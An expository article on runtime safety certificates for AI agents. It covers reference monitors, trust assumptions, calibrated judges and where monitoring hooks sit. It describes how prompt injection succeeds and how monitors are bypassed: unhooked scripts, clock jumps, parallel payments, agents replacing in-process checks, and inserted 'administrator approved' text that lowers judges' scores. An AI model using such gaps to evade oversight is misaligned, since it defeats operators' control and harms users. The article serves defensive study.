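# Runtime safety certificates for AI agents and the monitoring layer they trust

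## What a runtime safety certificate is and which components it relies on

A runtime safety certificate is a proof or a statistical bound about an AI agent's actions while it runs. It establishes, under stated assumptions, that a monitoring program will stop every action of some forbidden kind, or that forbidden actions will stay rarer than a chosen rate. Unlike a test, it also covers cases nobody tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Many of those assumptions concern the monitoring program and the components that supply its inputs. Security engineers worked on the same dependence on monitoring components for shared military computers in the early 1970s, and much of their vocabulary is now used for AI agents.

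### Agents and irreversible actions

A language model produces only text, so a tool-using agent connects it to software that can act. The model writes a request, such as a transfer of $500 to some account, and a program executes it and returns the result as text. The model then picks its next step. The tools can be almost anything with a software interface, including email, bank transfers, file editing and other companies' services. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes such an agent as a long-lived control loop that may stay resident for days or weeks and whose actions do not follow from fixed program logic.

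Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitoring system for agents, sorts them by where they take effect. A monitor can apply a file change to a copy and discard the copy later. A request to an outside party is generally irreversible once sent, so checking a payment or email afterwards is too late.

The alternative, making the model itself reliable, is difficult because text from web pages, files and messages that other people wrote enters the model alongside the user's instructions. An attacker can plant an instruction in that text, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Hempel and colleagues measured how often this works using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection cases. An undefended agent built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0% of them. The rate was 49.2%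 when the untrusted text was marked as data and 44.6% when the user's task was repeated after it. A separate detector model reduced the rate to 9.5%, but the agent then completed only 40.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the detector. An undefended agent built on Qwen3.6-35B carried out the attacker's goal in 28.3% of cases.

Better models may lower these rates much further, but each rate would still apply to one model and one set of attacks, and the operator would have to measure again after every update. Sharma and Shah conclude, as engineers usually do, that the model's output should be treated as a proposal and that separate, deterministic software should decide whether to carry it out.

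### One payment through five stages

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user. One policy caps the total any recipient may receive in a day. Suppose the cap is $1,000, and the assistant paid a plumber $400 this morning and now proposes to pay him another $500.

In the first step, *capture*, the instrumentation (the hooks, proxies and sensors around the agent) receives the attempted action and turns it into an event record, here a $500 transfer to the plumber this afternoon. Hempel and colleagues give each event five fields: channel, direction, operation, outside target and content. The instrumentation passes the record on while the payment waits.

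*Transport* delivers each event to where the totals are kept. In a small system it is a function call inside one program, and in a large one it may be a message across a network. It should deliver each event unchanged, once, and in the right order. Transport is easy to leave out of the diagram because it adds nothing of its own.

*Aggregation* receives the event and combines it with what the monitor already knows. In Ray's design the monitor keeps one counter for each pair of recipient *k* and day *w*, and a clock that the system trusts supplies the day. For a proposed amount *v* and a cap *c*, the sum that matters is

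spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*.

Here the left side is $400 + $500, so aggregation passes on a would-be total of $900.

*Decision* receives that total, compares it with the policy and passes on a verdict. Because $900 is within the cap, the verdict is to allow. Ray's gate can also block an action or substitute a different one. The monitor of Hempel and colleagues has another option, which is to defer the action until there is more evidence about it.

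*Enforcement* receives the verdict and the waiting payment, and either lets the payment go to the bank or replaces it with an operation that has no outside effect. Only payments that went out count towards the total. If the assistant next proposes a $200 payment, the total would come to $1,100, so the monitor blocks it. The counter stays at $900, and a later payment of $100 would still go through. When the clock reaches the next day, a new counter starts at zero.

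Real systems divide the pipeline differently. Sharma and Shah's pipeline validates the request, applies policy, risk and budget checks, executes the request in a restricted environment, checks the output and adds an entry to an append-only log. The daily cap would be part of their budget check, which combines aggregation and decision. The five-stage split is still useful because each stage can fail while the other four work.

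### What the certificate covers

Ray uses the word "certified" in two senses, and the assistant needs both. For the daily cap, the certificate is a proof that the transfers that go through never exceed the cap, whatever sequence of transfers the agent proposes. The proof holds without any assumptions about the agent, which may be confused or under an attacker's control.

Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. No exact rule can determine whether a text contains personal information, so the monitor relies on a judge, typically another model, which scores each email, sometimes wrongly. The certificate for this policy is statistical. The operator takes a sample of known violations and sets the blocking threshold so that the chance of an unsafe episode, averaged over episodes and possible samples, stays below a chosen level. This guarantee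 holds only if future violations resemble the sampled ones.

A monitor that blocks everything satisfies a bound of this kind, so the bound can be true but useless. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to a 5% risk level, every resulting threshold blocked everything. The small sample probably explains much of this (he had 35 violations and split them in half for calibration), but an operator who read only the certificate would not know that the monitor blocks everything.

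Ray states that neither sense amounts to safety in general. The cap does not stop the assistant from paying $900 to the wrong plumber. The proof is also about counters and events, so it assumes that every transfer reaches the counter and that the clock is right. Conditions like these, which the certificate needs but does not prove, are trust assumptions.

### Trusted components and single points of failure

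Security engineers call the set of components that a guarantee relies on its trusted computing base. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For certificates, it works better to count a component as part of the base if its failure can break the guarantee. This test includes the clock in the payments example, which few people would call a protection mechanism, because a clock that jumps ahead by a day opens a new $1,000 allowance.

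The same test shows that the base depends on the guarantee. Sharma and Shah place the policy engine, mediation layer, sandbox controls and audit subsystem inside the base, and language models and classifiers outside it. They also concede that some policies, such as those about sensitive data, may need a classifier's output, and that deterministic enforcement then applies to the policy outcome and not to the classifier. For the email policy, however, that classifier is inside the base, because one wrong score lets a forbidden email out, while the payment cap does not depend on it. An operator therefore has to define the base separately for each guarantee.

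A component is trusted if the guarantee relies on it, and trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. A hastily written script that feeds the daily total becomes trusted as soon as somebody connects it, even though its quality has not changed. The dangerous components are those that are trusted but not trustworthy. An engineer can either collect the missing evidence or redesign the system so that the guarantee no longer relies on them.

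The dictionary entry *Single Point Of Failure* from SNIA, a storage-industry association, defines the term as one component or path whose failure would make a system inoperable. A certificate needs a slightly different definition, in which the failure of one component would void the guarantee, because the worst failures leave the system running. Payments still go out and no error message appears. By this definition, every stage is a single point of failure in a pipeline that has one copy of each stage in sequence.

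### The reference monitor and complete mediation

These ideas go back to a study for the US Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about what it called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write programs. An agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position, since it acts with permissions its owner gave it.

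The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three conditions to any implementation:

- It must be tamper-proof. If somebody can alter the mechanism, its checks mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
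- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates meeting the size condition with being provably correct. The panel had little faith in testing by attack. Teams of hired attackers had succeeded against every system they were known to have tried, and Anderson added that even a failed attack would show only that the system's security was unknown.

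He applied the conditions to a commercial machine of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check, and a number of successful penetrations had already shown that it could be tampered with.

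Anderson also noted that the concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the hardware works, and that other measures protect the premises and the communication lines. These would now be called trust assumptions, and the one about communication lines has a direct counterpart in the transport stage of an agent monitor.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the condition about invocation into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. It also calls for caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have lapsed, as when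 a user has just revoked an assistant's access to a bank account.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that gaps in mediation last so long because people seldom attempt forbidden access in ordinary use, so the gaps produce no symptoms. They recommended that systems deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, because a mistake in such a design tends to block legitimate use, and people complain. If a system instead lists what to forbid, people may never notice a mistake, since it tends to allow access that should have been denied.

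The meaning of "certify" has changed since then. For Saltzer and Schroeder in the 1970s, it meant checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. Ray's 2026 certificates are about the agent's actions, and Ray assumes that the mechanism already has those properties.

### The same conditions in a 2026 agent system

KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, runs an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine and runs the monitor outside it, on the host computer. Effects can leave the virtual machine only through file operations, network requests and the user's terminal, so a script the agent wrote goes through the same monitor as an ordinary tool call. The design guarantees that, however the agent behaves, every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the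 monitor refuses becomes visible outside. Hempel and colleagues call this confinement.

The researchers do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects, a separate property they call authorization. A written policy covers the clear cases, and a second language model or a human decides the rest. On AgentDojo, this arrangement cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. The result is good evidence about authorization but provides none about confinement, because the benchmark simulates its tools in memory and there was no virtual-machine boundary to test. The researchers passed the simulated calls to the monitor through an adapter.

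The confinement argument cites Anderson and requires the trusted computing base, which consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host, to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. The design ensures that it is always invoked, provided that the channels it mediates are the only ones. The other two conditions rest on the assumption that the host and the monitor are trusted and correct. The design also assumes that the company running the agent's model does not collude with an attacker, so the monitor logs traffic on the connection to that company but always releases it. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for this last assumption.

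All this is helpfully stated in the open, so readers can dispute it. The size condition looks the hardest to meet. The base includes a hypervisor, a layered file system, a proxy that decrypts network traffic and the host's operating system, and Anderson's panel had already judged 300,000 instructions too many to check.

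## How the trust assumption enters the proof

A monitor works on records of an agent's actions, so a theorem about the monitor applies directly only to those records, while safety depends on what the agent actually did. Every certificate has to connect the two somehow, and KAIROS does this by assuming that the host and the monitor are correct. The assumption is easy to miss because it often appears in a definition rather than among the numbered premises.

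### The recorded trace and the real one

A trace is a sequence of events. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that collect reports from several machines, and it distinguishes two traces. The true trace *T* contains every event the machines emitted, and the received stream *R* contains the events that reached the monitor. The attacker can delay or drop reports but cannot forge them, so every event in *R* is also in *T*. For an agent, the true trace has to begin one step earlier, with effects in the world, because a transfer that no hook detects never becomes an event.

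If the transfers in *R* already exceed a cap, the real total exceeds it too, whatever events are missing. If they stay under the cap, we can conclude that the real total does too only when the evidence is known to be complete. Safety certificates nearly always need this second, harder conclusion. Kekatos and colleagues call it a "silent false all-clear" when a monitor reports no violation and complete evidence but the true trace contains a violation.

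A theorem about the record carries over to the world if six conditions hold:

- The instrumentation records every relevant action.
- Each record is true, so the recipient and amount match what the bank will execute.
- The records carry the right times and arrive in the right order.
- Each record arrives before the decisions that depend on it.
- Aggregation combines the records correctly and counts each one once.
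- The enforcement point carries out the verdict, and does so on the same action that the monitor checked.

Ordinary operation can break several of these assumptions without an attacker. Bartocci (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, discusses programs that temporarily switch off their own monitoring because it takes too much time, which leaves gaps in the trace. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor treating a damaged stream as the original may miss a violation or report one that never happened. Even when every event arrives within a known maximum delay, as in *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024), any number of events may have happened in the most recent interval of that length without yet reaching the monitor.

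Kekatos and colleagues prove that even a clever monitor sometimes cannot tell that a report is missing. Suppose the assistant pays through two services, and each reports its transfers to the monitor. On Monday the card service makes a $400 transfer that takes the total over the cap, and the network loses the report. On Tuesday the card service makes no transfer, and the total stays within the cap. The monitor has the same information on both days, so if it must answer either "within the cap" or "over the cap" by a deadline, it will be wrong on one of them. It therefore needs a third answer, "unknown". The proof covers violations whose evidence comes from at least two sources, when messages can take any length of time to arrive.

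The researchers also ran monitors for a swarm of four surveillance robots in which nine real violations occurred. Monitors that each watched a single robot silently gave a false all-clear for all nine. A central monitor that could not report missing evidence did so for three. A protocol that numbers each robot's events, expects regular reports and returns "unknown" when something is missing gave no false all-clears. For a monitor that controls payments, failing closed would normally mean holding the payment when the result is "unknown".

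### Exact enforcement relative to given predicates

Ray's Theorem 1 concerns a gate that must decide before each action and cannot take anything back. Such a gate enforces a policy exactly if it never lets a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and never interferes with an agent that complies. Ray proves that a gate can do both if and only if the policy meets two requirements.

The policy must be a safety property, meaning every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the trace. A $1,000 spending cap qualifies because it is violated as soon as the total passes that amount. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the confirmation might still come however long the wait has been. A gate that withholds the payment in the meantime also interferes with an agent that was going to confirm.

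The other requirement is that a simple machine with a fixed set of states, a few memory cells and some counters can recognise which beginnings are still acceptable. The machine may consult a fixed list of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions answered from outside, such as whether an email contains personal information. Theorem 1 assumes the answers are correct.

In the useful half of the proof, the gate runs the machine and blocks any action that would take it into a forbidden state. For the daily cap *c*, the machine is the counter already described, here called *S*. It starts at zero and changes only when the gate allows a transfer that keeps the total at or below *c*. So *S* ≤ *c* holds at the start and after every step, for any sequence of proposals.

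Ray defines a gate as a function of the history of effects so far, the proposed action, and the predicate answers or judge scores. In a deployed system, some component has to supply that history, but the argument doesn't mention instrumentation, and the induction holds even if the history is wrong. In that case *S* still never exceeds *c*, but *S* is no longer the amount of money that left the account. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) similarly defines a monitor as sound if its verdicts are sound for all *valid* observation sequences, so the definition doesn't cover invalid ones.

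### The payments example with a missing record and a wrong clock

Suppose the assistant, still under the $1,000 daily cap, proposes transfers of $400, $400 and $300 to the plumber on one day. With a complete record, the monitor allows the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to $1,100. Now suppose the assistant makes the second transfer through a script that contacts the bank directly, a route with no hook.

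| Transfer | Real total afterwards | Total in the monitor's record | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $400 | The monitor allows it |
| $400 (by script) | $800 | $400 | It goes out unchecked |
| $300 | $1,100 | $700 | The monitor allows it |

Theorem 1, which guarantees that the recorded transfers stay within $1,000, still holds because they total $700. The proof is correct, and the monitor's code has no bug. An auditor who reran the policy over the log would also find nothing wrong, because the same transfer is missing from the log.

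A wrong clock has the same effect even when the record contains every transfer. Ray attaches a day number *w* = ⌊*t*/*W*⌋ to each transfer, where *t* is the time on the clock, *W* is the length of a day and the brackets mean rounding down. If the clock jumps past midnight after the second transfer, the monitor counts $800 under one day and $300 under the next. Both totals are within the cap, although $1,100 went out on one real day. Ray states explicitly that the monitor enforces the cap for whatever sequence of day numbers it receives, and that readers can treat those numbers as calendar days only if a trusted component outside the proof supplies them correctly.

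A stopped clock causes the opposite fault. New payments keep counting against the day the clock stopped, so the monitor starts blocking legitimate ones, which users will soon report.

### A threshold calibrated on known violations

Ray's Theorem 4 gives the statistical bound for policies, such as the email policy, that depend on a fallible judge. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Let *H* be the number of steps in an episode, δ the accepted probability that at least one violation gets through during it, and *n* the number of known violations in the operator's sample.

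Ray first divides the risk equally among the *H* steps, so each step may miss a violation with probability at most δ/*H*. It then sets the threshold using conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee from a finite sample without assuming a particular distribution of scores. The operator sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌊(*n* + 1)δ/*H*⌋ as the threshold. The score of a new violation of the same kind is equally likely to land at any of the *n* + 1 places in the ordering, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most δ/*H*. Adding these probabilities over *H* steps gives a risk of at most δ for the episode.

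The formula for the position also explains why all 23 of Ray's judges blocked everything at the 5% level. He tested single actions, so *H* was 1, and half of his 35 violations is 17 or 18. With *n* = 18, the position is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. There is no score at position zero, so the rule blocks every action. This result does not depend on the judge's quality, so a perfect judge would also have blocked everything.

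The operator needs at least *H*/δ − 1 known violations to get a threshold that lets anything through. That is 19 for a single step at 5%, 999 for a single step at 0.1%, and 399 for a 20-step episode at 5%. An operator can avoid the factor *H* by calibrating on whole episodes, but then has to collect episodes that resemble future ones.

Ray calibrated each judge at four risk levels, for a total of 92 combinations. In 24 of them, the threshold blocked everything. In 26, the upper confidence limit on the share of missed violations was at or below the target. In the remaining 42, the measured share met the target but the upper limit did not, and Ray declines to call such results certificates. The open-weight judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations at the 10% level but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At the 20% level it missed 13.8%, with an upper limit of 26.4%, which is above the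 target. The judges saw only short task instructions, without the context a deployed monitor would have, so these figures are better evidence of how calibration can block legitimate requests than of how well a current judge would perform.

The bound depends on exchangeability, the condition that the sampled violations and the future ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. The method works well when this holds. In Ray's simulation of an artificial judge, 4.86% of 20-step episodes were unsafe, against a target of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to separate fields of a tool call, such as the account and the amount when an agent pays an invoice. It uses the word "certificate" only where exchangeability holds or after recalibration, which seems a good habit.

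The monitoring layer can break exchangeability even when the judge is unchanged. Suppose an instrumentation update truncates long emails before the judge scores them. The new scores are then based on a different kind of text from the calibration sample, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, even though the model, the threshold and the policy are unchanged. An email sent by an unmonitored route receives no score at all.

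### When an attacker can change what the judge reads

Ray's Theorem 5 deals with a deliberate change to the judge's input. The attacker knows the judge and the threshold, and may alter the text the judge sees within some budget, for example by inserting up to a fixed number of tokens (word fragments) into a tool's output. The action itself stays the same. Let η be the largest increase in the probability of missing a violation that such changes can cause, at any threshold. Each step now has a miss probability of at most δ/*H* + η, so over the episode

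P(unsafe) ≤ δ + *H*·η,

or 1 if the sum is larger than 1.

The second term soon dominates. If η is only 0.2, five steps push the bound to 1, where it guarantees nothing. Ray added 16 tokens to each text, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the probability of missing a violation rose by between 0.2 and 0.6 for eight of the eleven judges he tested this way. Because the threshold was fixed, this experiment does not show what happens to a calibrated gate. In a smaller test with 60 labelled tool calls, Ray calibrated a 3-billion-parameter judge to a 10% miss rate. It missed 3.7% of the unaltered violations and 88.9% after the strongest of the rewordings he tried.

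An operator can in principle restore the original bound by calibrating to the stricter target δ/*H* − η. This requires proof that η is smaller than δ/*H*, which is 0.0025 for 20 steps at δ = 5%. Testing attacks cannot prove this, because a successful attack gives only a lower bound on η. The correction is sound but seems unusable with the judges Ray tested.

Theorem 5 is still instructive because it quantifies the effect of tampering with the judge's input, which would otherwise simply be assumed not to happen. In classical assume-guarantee reasoning, each component promises something provided that its inputs meet a condition, and any violation of the condition voids the promise. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts that weaken in proportion to the violation. They concede that this requires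 a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and that no adequate measure exists yet for the meaning of the text that language models handle.

### Adding the probability that the assumptions fail

Most trust assumptions have no such term in the theorem. The operator can still account for them from outside. Let *A* be the event that every trust assumption holds during an episode, and let *q* be the probability that at least one fails. The certificate gives P(unsafe | *A*) ≤ δ. By the ordinary rules of probability,

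P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | *A*)(1 − *q*) + P(unsafe | not *A*)·*q* ≤ δ(1 − *q*) + *q* ≤ δ + *q*.

The first inequality replaces P(unsafe | not *A*) by 1, since the certificate says nothing about that case.

With δ = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the bound is about 0.011. If the operator makes δ a thousand times smaller, through a much larger sample and a better judge, the bound falls only to about 0.010, and no improvement in δ can bring it below *q*. An exact certificate such as the payment cap has δ = 0, so the bound for the real total is *q*.

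This derivation has a small gap when the certificate bounds the average risk over all episodes, as Ray's Theorem 4 does. If records tend to go missing in easy episodes, the episodes where *A* holds are harder than average, and the risk among them could exceed δ. We can avoid this problem by comparing the real system with an ideal one that has the same agent and a perfect monitoring layer, so that the certificate fully applies. The real system behaves exactly like the ideal one as long as *A* holds, so it can be unsafe only if the ideal one is unsafe or *A* fails. These two events have probabilities of at most δ and *q*, which gives the same bound of δ + *q*.

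In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same decomposition to criticise scientific reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the estimate becomes just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. They also collected cases of hidden error in work that many people had relied on. For example, a search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists. A monitor's code could easily contain a similar bug.

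The second factor in their example is the chance that a flawed argument leads to disaster, which they set at one in a thousand. The estimated risk from accidental faults in a monitor should be reduced in a similar way. If a network loses 1% of transfer records at random, most of the lost records will belong to days when the total was well below the cap, so the true rate of violations will be far below 1%.

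When there is an attacker, replacing P(unsafe | not *A*) by 1 in the derivation is roughly accurate rather than pessimistic. Kekatos and colleagues observe that an adversary will suppress precisely the evidence that would expose a violation. For example, someone who knows that scripts bypass the payment hook will send the forbidden payment by script, which makes P(unsafe | not *A*) close to 1.

An attacker also changes the meaning of *q*. When losses are random, an operator can estimate their rate from old logs and expect it to continue. A gap that an attacker can use at will has no such rate, because the logs may show no trouble for years until someone finds the gap and uses it in every episode from then on. For security purposes, *q* is better understood as the probability that a usable gap exists and that somebody finds it. This is much harder to estimate than a loss rate, and the later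 discussion of how to state and bound the remaining trust covers the methods for doing so.

### Seven assumptions stated openly

Someone has to write down what *q* covers before anyone can estimate it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running tool-using agents, states in a single sentence its main assumption that the host application and the enforcement mechanism are part of the trusted computing base. The statement is candid and identifies which components an operator must trust, but it doesn't specify what those components have to do.

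Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a far more useful list. The paper studies agents whose steps a trusted planner fixes before the model reads any untrusted content. It asks whether an injected instruction can leak more of the user's data than the task itself could reveal. One of its main theorems concerns a monitor that withdraws, at the first untrusted read, every tool an injected instruction could call, and never gives those tools back. Under that rule an injection leaks nothing extra, provided that each injection is a single call and that the model's moments of obedience follow a schedule fixed in advance. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics. To transfer the result to a running system, Dongol requires seven things of the software around the model:

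- *Trusted execution*: a trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change its steps.
- *Complete mediation*: the model has no route to a tool or an untrusted source except the monitor, and the monitor decides "one request at a time".
- *Mediated reads*: untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read. Otherwise the content could arrive before the monitor withdraws the tools.
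- *Silent denials*: a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see. Where refusals are visible, for instance through an error message, Dongol analyses a stronger attacker.
- *Limited observation*: the attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps. Even showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server.
- *Fresh sessions*: a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, including anything outside the visible context.
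- *Trusted channels*: the attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not qualify.

Each item describes behaviour that an engineer can check in a particular system, and Dongol does some of this checking. A test harness that checks and executes every call itself, as AgentDojo's does, satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads. A system whose memory carries over between sessions fails the fresh-session requirement, and an agent with an unmonitored browser also breaks the assumptions.

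The words "one request at a time" matter because an agent can exceed a spending cap even when every payment goes through the monitor. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and an agent proposes two $600 payments to the plumber in parallel. If the monitor checks each against a counter that still stands at zero, both pass, and $1,200 goes out.

The list is specific to Dongol's theorems, and another certificate would need a different one. It omits the clock that the payment cap depends on. It also omits the correctness of the monitor's own code, because Dongol treats the monitor as trusted from the start. Ray recommends that guardrail developers publish a comparable statement with their results. The statement would name the policy language, the predicates and trusted metadata, the target error rates, and whether the agent can see that the monitor has blocked it. For a statistical certificate, it would also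 give the population from which the calibration sample was drawn and the margin allowed for attacks.

The operator can split *q* into a part for each listed assumption. The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), on structured arguments for the safety of engineered systems, similarly limits the doubt about a claim to the sum of the doubts about the claims beneath it. If seven assumptions each hold with 99% probability, *q* could therefore be as high as 7%. To guarantee *q* = 0.01 in this way, each would have to hold with a probability of about 99.86%.

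*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through sums of this kind and finds that confidence in the overall claim falls quickly, making high confidence difficult to reach. Improving the strongest assumptions helps little. Bensalem and colleagues, who bound the safety of three stacked layers in a similar way, note that strengthening one layer does not make up for a gap in another. The sum is conservative because it counts overlapping failures more than once, such as when a single unmonitored browser breaks both complete mediation and mediated reads.

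## Instrumentation: where events are captured and what each position misses

Whether a monitor's record is complete depends first on where the instrumentation sits. An engineer can put it inside the agent's process, at a gateway for tool calls, in the operating-system kernel, or at the edge of an isolated environment containing the whole agent. The same bank transfer, for example, leaves a different record at each of these positions.

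| Position | Record of a bank transfer | What the record depends on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Tool, recipient, amount, and the prompt behind the call | All the code in that process | Actions by code without a hook, such as a script the agent wrote |
| Gateway for tool calls | Tool, recipient, amount and caller | The gateway, the host and the adapters that describe each tool | Actions that take another route |
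| Kernel | A process connected to the bank's server and sent encrypted data | The kernel and the program that installs the hooks | Recipient, amount, and the request behind the transfer |
| Isolation boundary | The web request to the bank, after decryption | The isolation layer, the monitor and the host | The tool's name, and everything that stays inside the boundary |

As the hook moves away from the agent, the record generally becomes harder to tamper with and also harder to interpret.

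### Hooks inside the agent's process

An in-process hook is code that runs just before or after one of the agent program's own functions. Galileo Agent Control, launched in March 2026, works this way. A developer marks a function, which then checks its input or output against a policy and raises an error if the policy forbids the action. The hook has the most informative record available, because the user's request, the model's reply and the tool's arguments are all in the same program in readable form.

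The objection to this position is that the check shares the agent's address space, the memory that a program's code can read and write. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, argue that outside inputs influence what an agent does, and that an agent can often change the code running in its own program. It may be able to replace the code that contains the check, or perform the same action through a function that has no hook. Outside inputs can therefore reach the check through the agent. Dobrin and Chmiel attribute such bypasses to where the check sits, so they don't expect developers to end them by fixing one bug at a time.

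The argument depends mostly on its second step. If a model's output goes through a strict parser to five fixed tools, the model can't alter the program's memory unless a tool or a bug provides a way. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this limit and apply the argument only to systems with enough reach into their own runtime, which they call "escapable". Coding agents clearly qualify because they run code. Whether other agents qualify depends on how many exploitable bugs the surrounding program has.

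Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked for security bugs in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw builds prompts, parses replies, loads add-ons and checks permissions, all with the user's full privileges, and no internal boundary would contain a fault in any of these stages. Between 31 January and 15 May 2026, the project published 602 security advisories. The researchers could recover usable source code for 446, of which 146 were rated high or critical severity. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. They also point out that a correct permission check is useless if it runs after the action it was supposed to prevent.

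The team then wrote rules for two code scanners and tested them on 217 advisories collected after the rules were final. The rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. These figures are generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the fix later changed. On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings, and only six of the 50 sampled and checked by hand were correct.

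The scanners did worst at finding omissions. CodeQL with the new rules caught only half of the incomplete blocklists, because a list that lacks an entry looks like any other list. A missing hook would be hard to find for the same reason. The study covers a single runtime, but it suggests that operators should not assume an agent's process is a safe place for a monitor.

Dobrin and Chmiel's own design moves the control into a separate process that the agent cannot modify. They also require that the control sit on the only path to any consequential action, that everything stop when the control is unavailable, and that there be a signed log outsiders can check. Separation alone would still let an action bypass the control. In the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a published design pattern, a separate service makes the decision, but the agent's runtime has to call that service and obey the answer.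 If the runtime skips the call, the service has no record of the action.

The "only path" property depends on how engineers arrange networks and permissions around the control, so inspecting the control's code cannot establish it. In Dobrin and Chmiel's system, a build check rejects deployments that lack one of four checkpoints, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped one. Some of the checkpoints, including a hook at the tool call and a client library, appear to run in the application's own code, so the guarantee depends on the networks and permissions around them. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the host and the network are trustworthy. Their tests recorded no bypass in 6,240 authorization requests, and the later discussion of remaining trust covers what such a count can show.

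### A gateway for tool calls

A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool call, checks it and forwards it. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such calls, which provides a convenient place to insert a gateway. The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments in structured form, so it can see much of what a call means, as an in-process hook can.

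Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested what a control in this position has to check. The benchmark defines eight invariants:

- A tool's description cannot grant permission for anything.
- A human approval counts only if a matching permission already exists.
- The system determines for itself which resource a call would touch, whatever the caller claims.
- Each permission belongs to one authenticated caller.
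- A permission covers a stated action and resource, and it can expire or be revoked.
- An explicit transfer of labelled data must satisfy rules at both the source and the destination.
- Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
- An approval belongs to one request and works once.

Liu built two systems that enforce all eight invariants: a gateway with a permission list, and a central runtime called HCP that manages tasks and data itself. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. A connection without these checks let all 18 through, and a setup with common safeguards such as ownership checks and approval prompts let 11 through. Because Liu wrote the cases around the invariants, the perfect scores show that the checks work as intended but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

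Liu also made 16 copies of HCP, each lacking one mechanism, and reran the benchmark. Removing permission matching let six more violations succeed, while removing the audit record let no additional violations through. A monitor can therefore block perfectly while recording nothing, so good blocking does not show that the log is complete. Removing the check on which resource a call touches also left the score unchanged, but a separate test then showed an unauthorized read, so the benchmark's 18 cases are too few to reveal every missing check.

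In tests with live models, DeepSeek carried out four attacker goals when unguarded, and the two systems blocked every such attempt in the guarded sessions. A GPT model made no such attempts, so its sessions provide no evidence about blocking.

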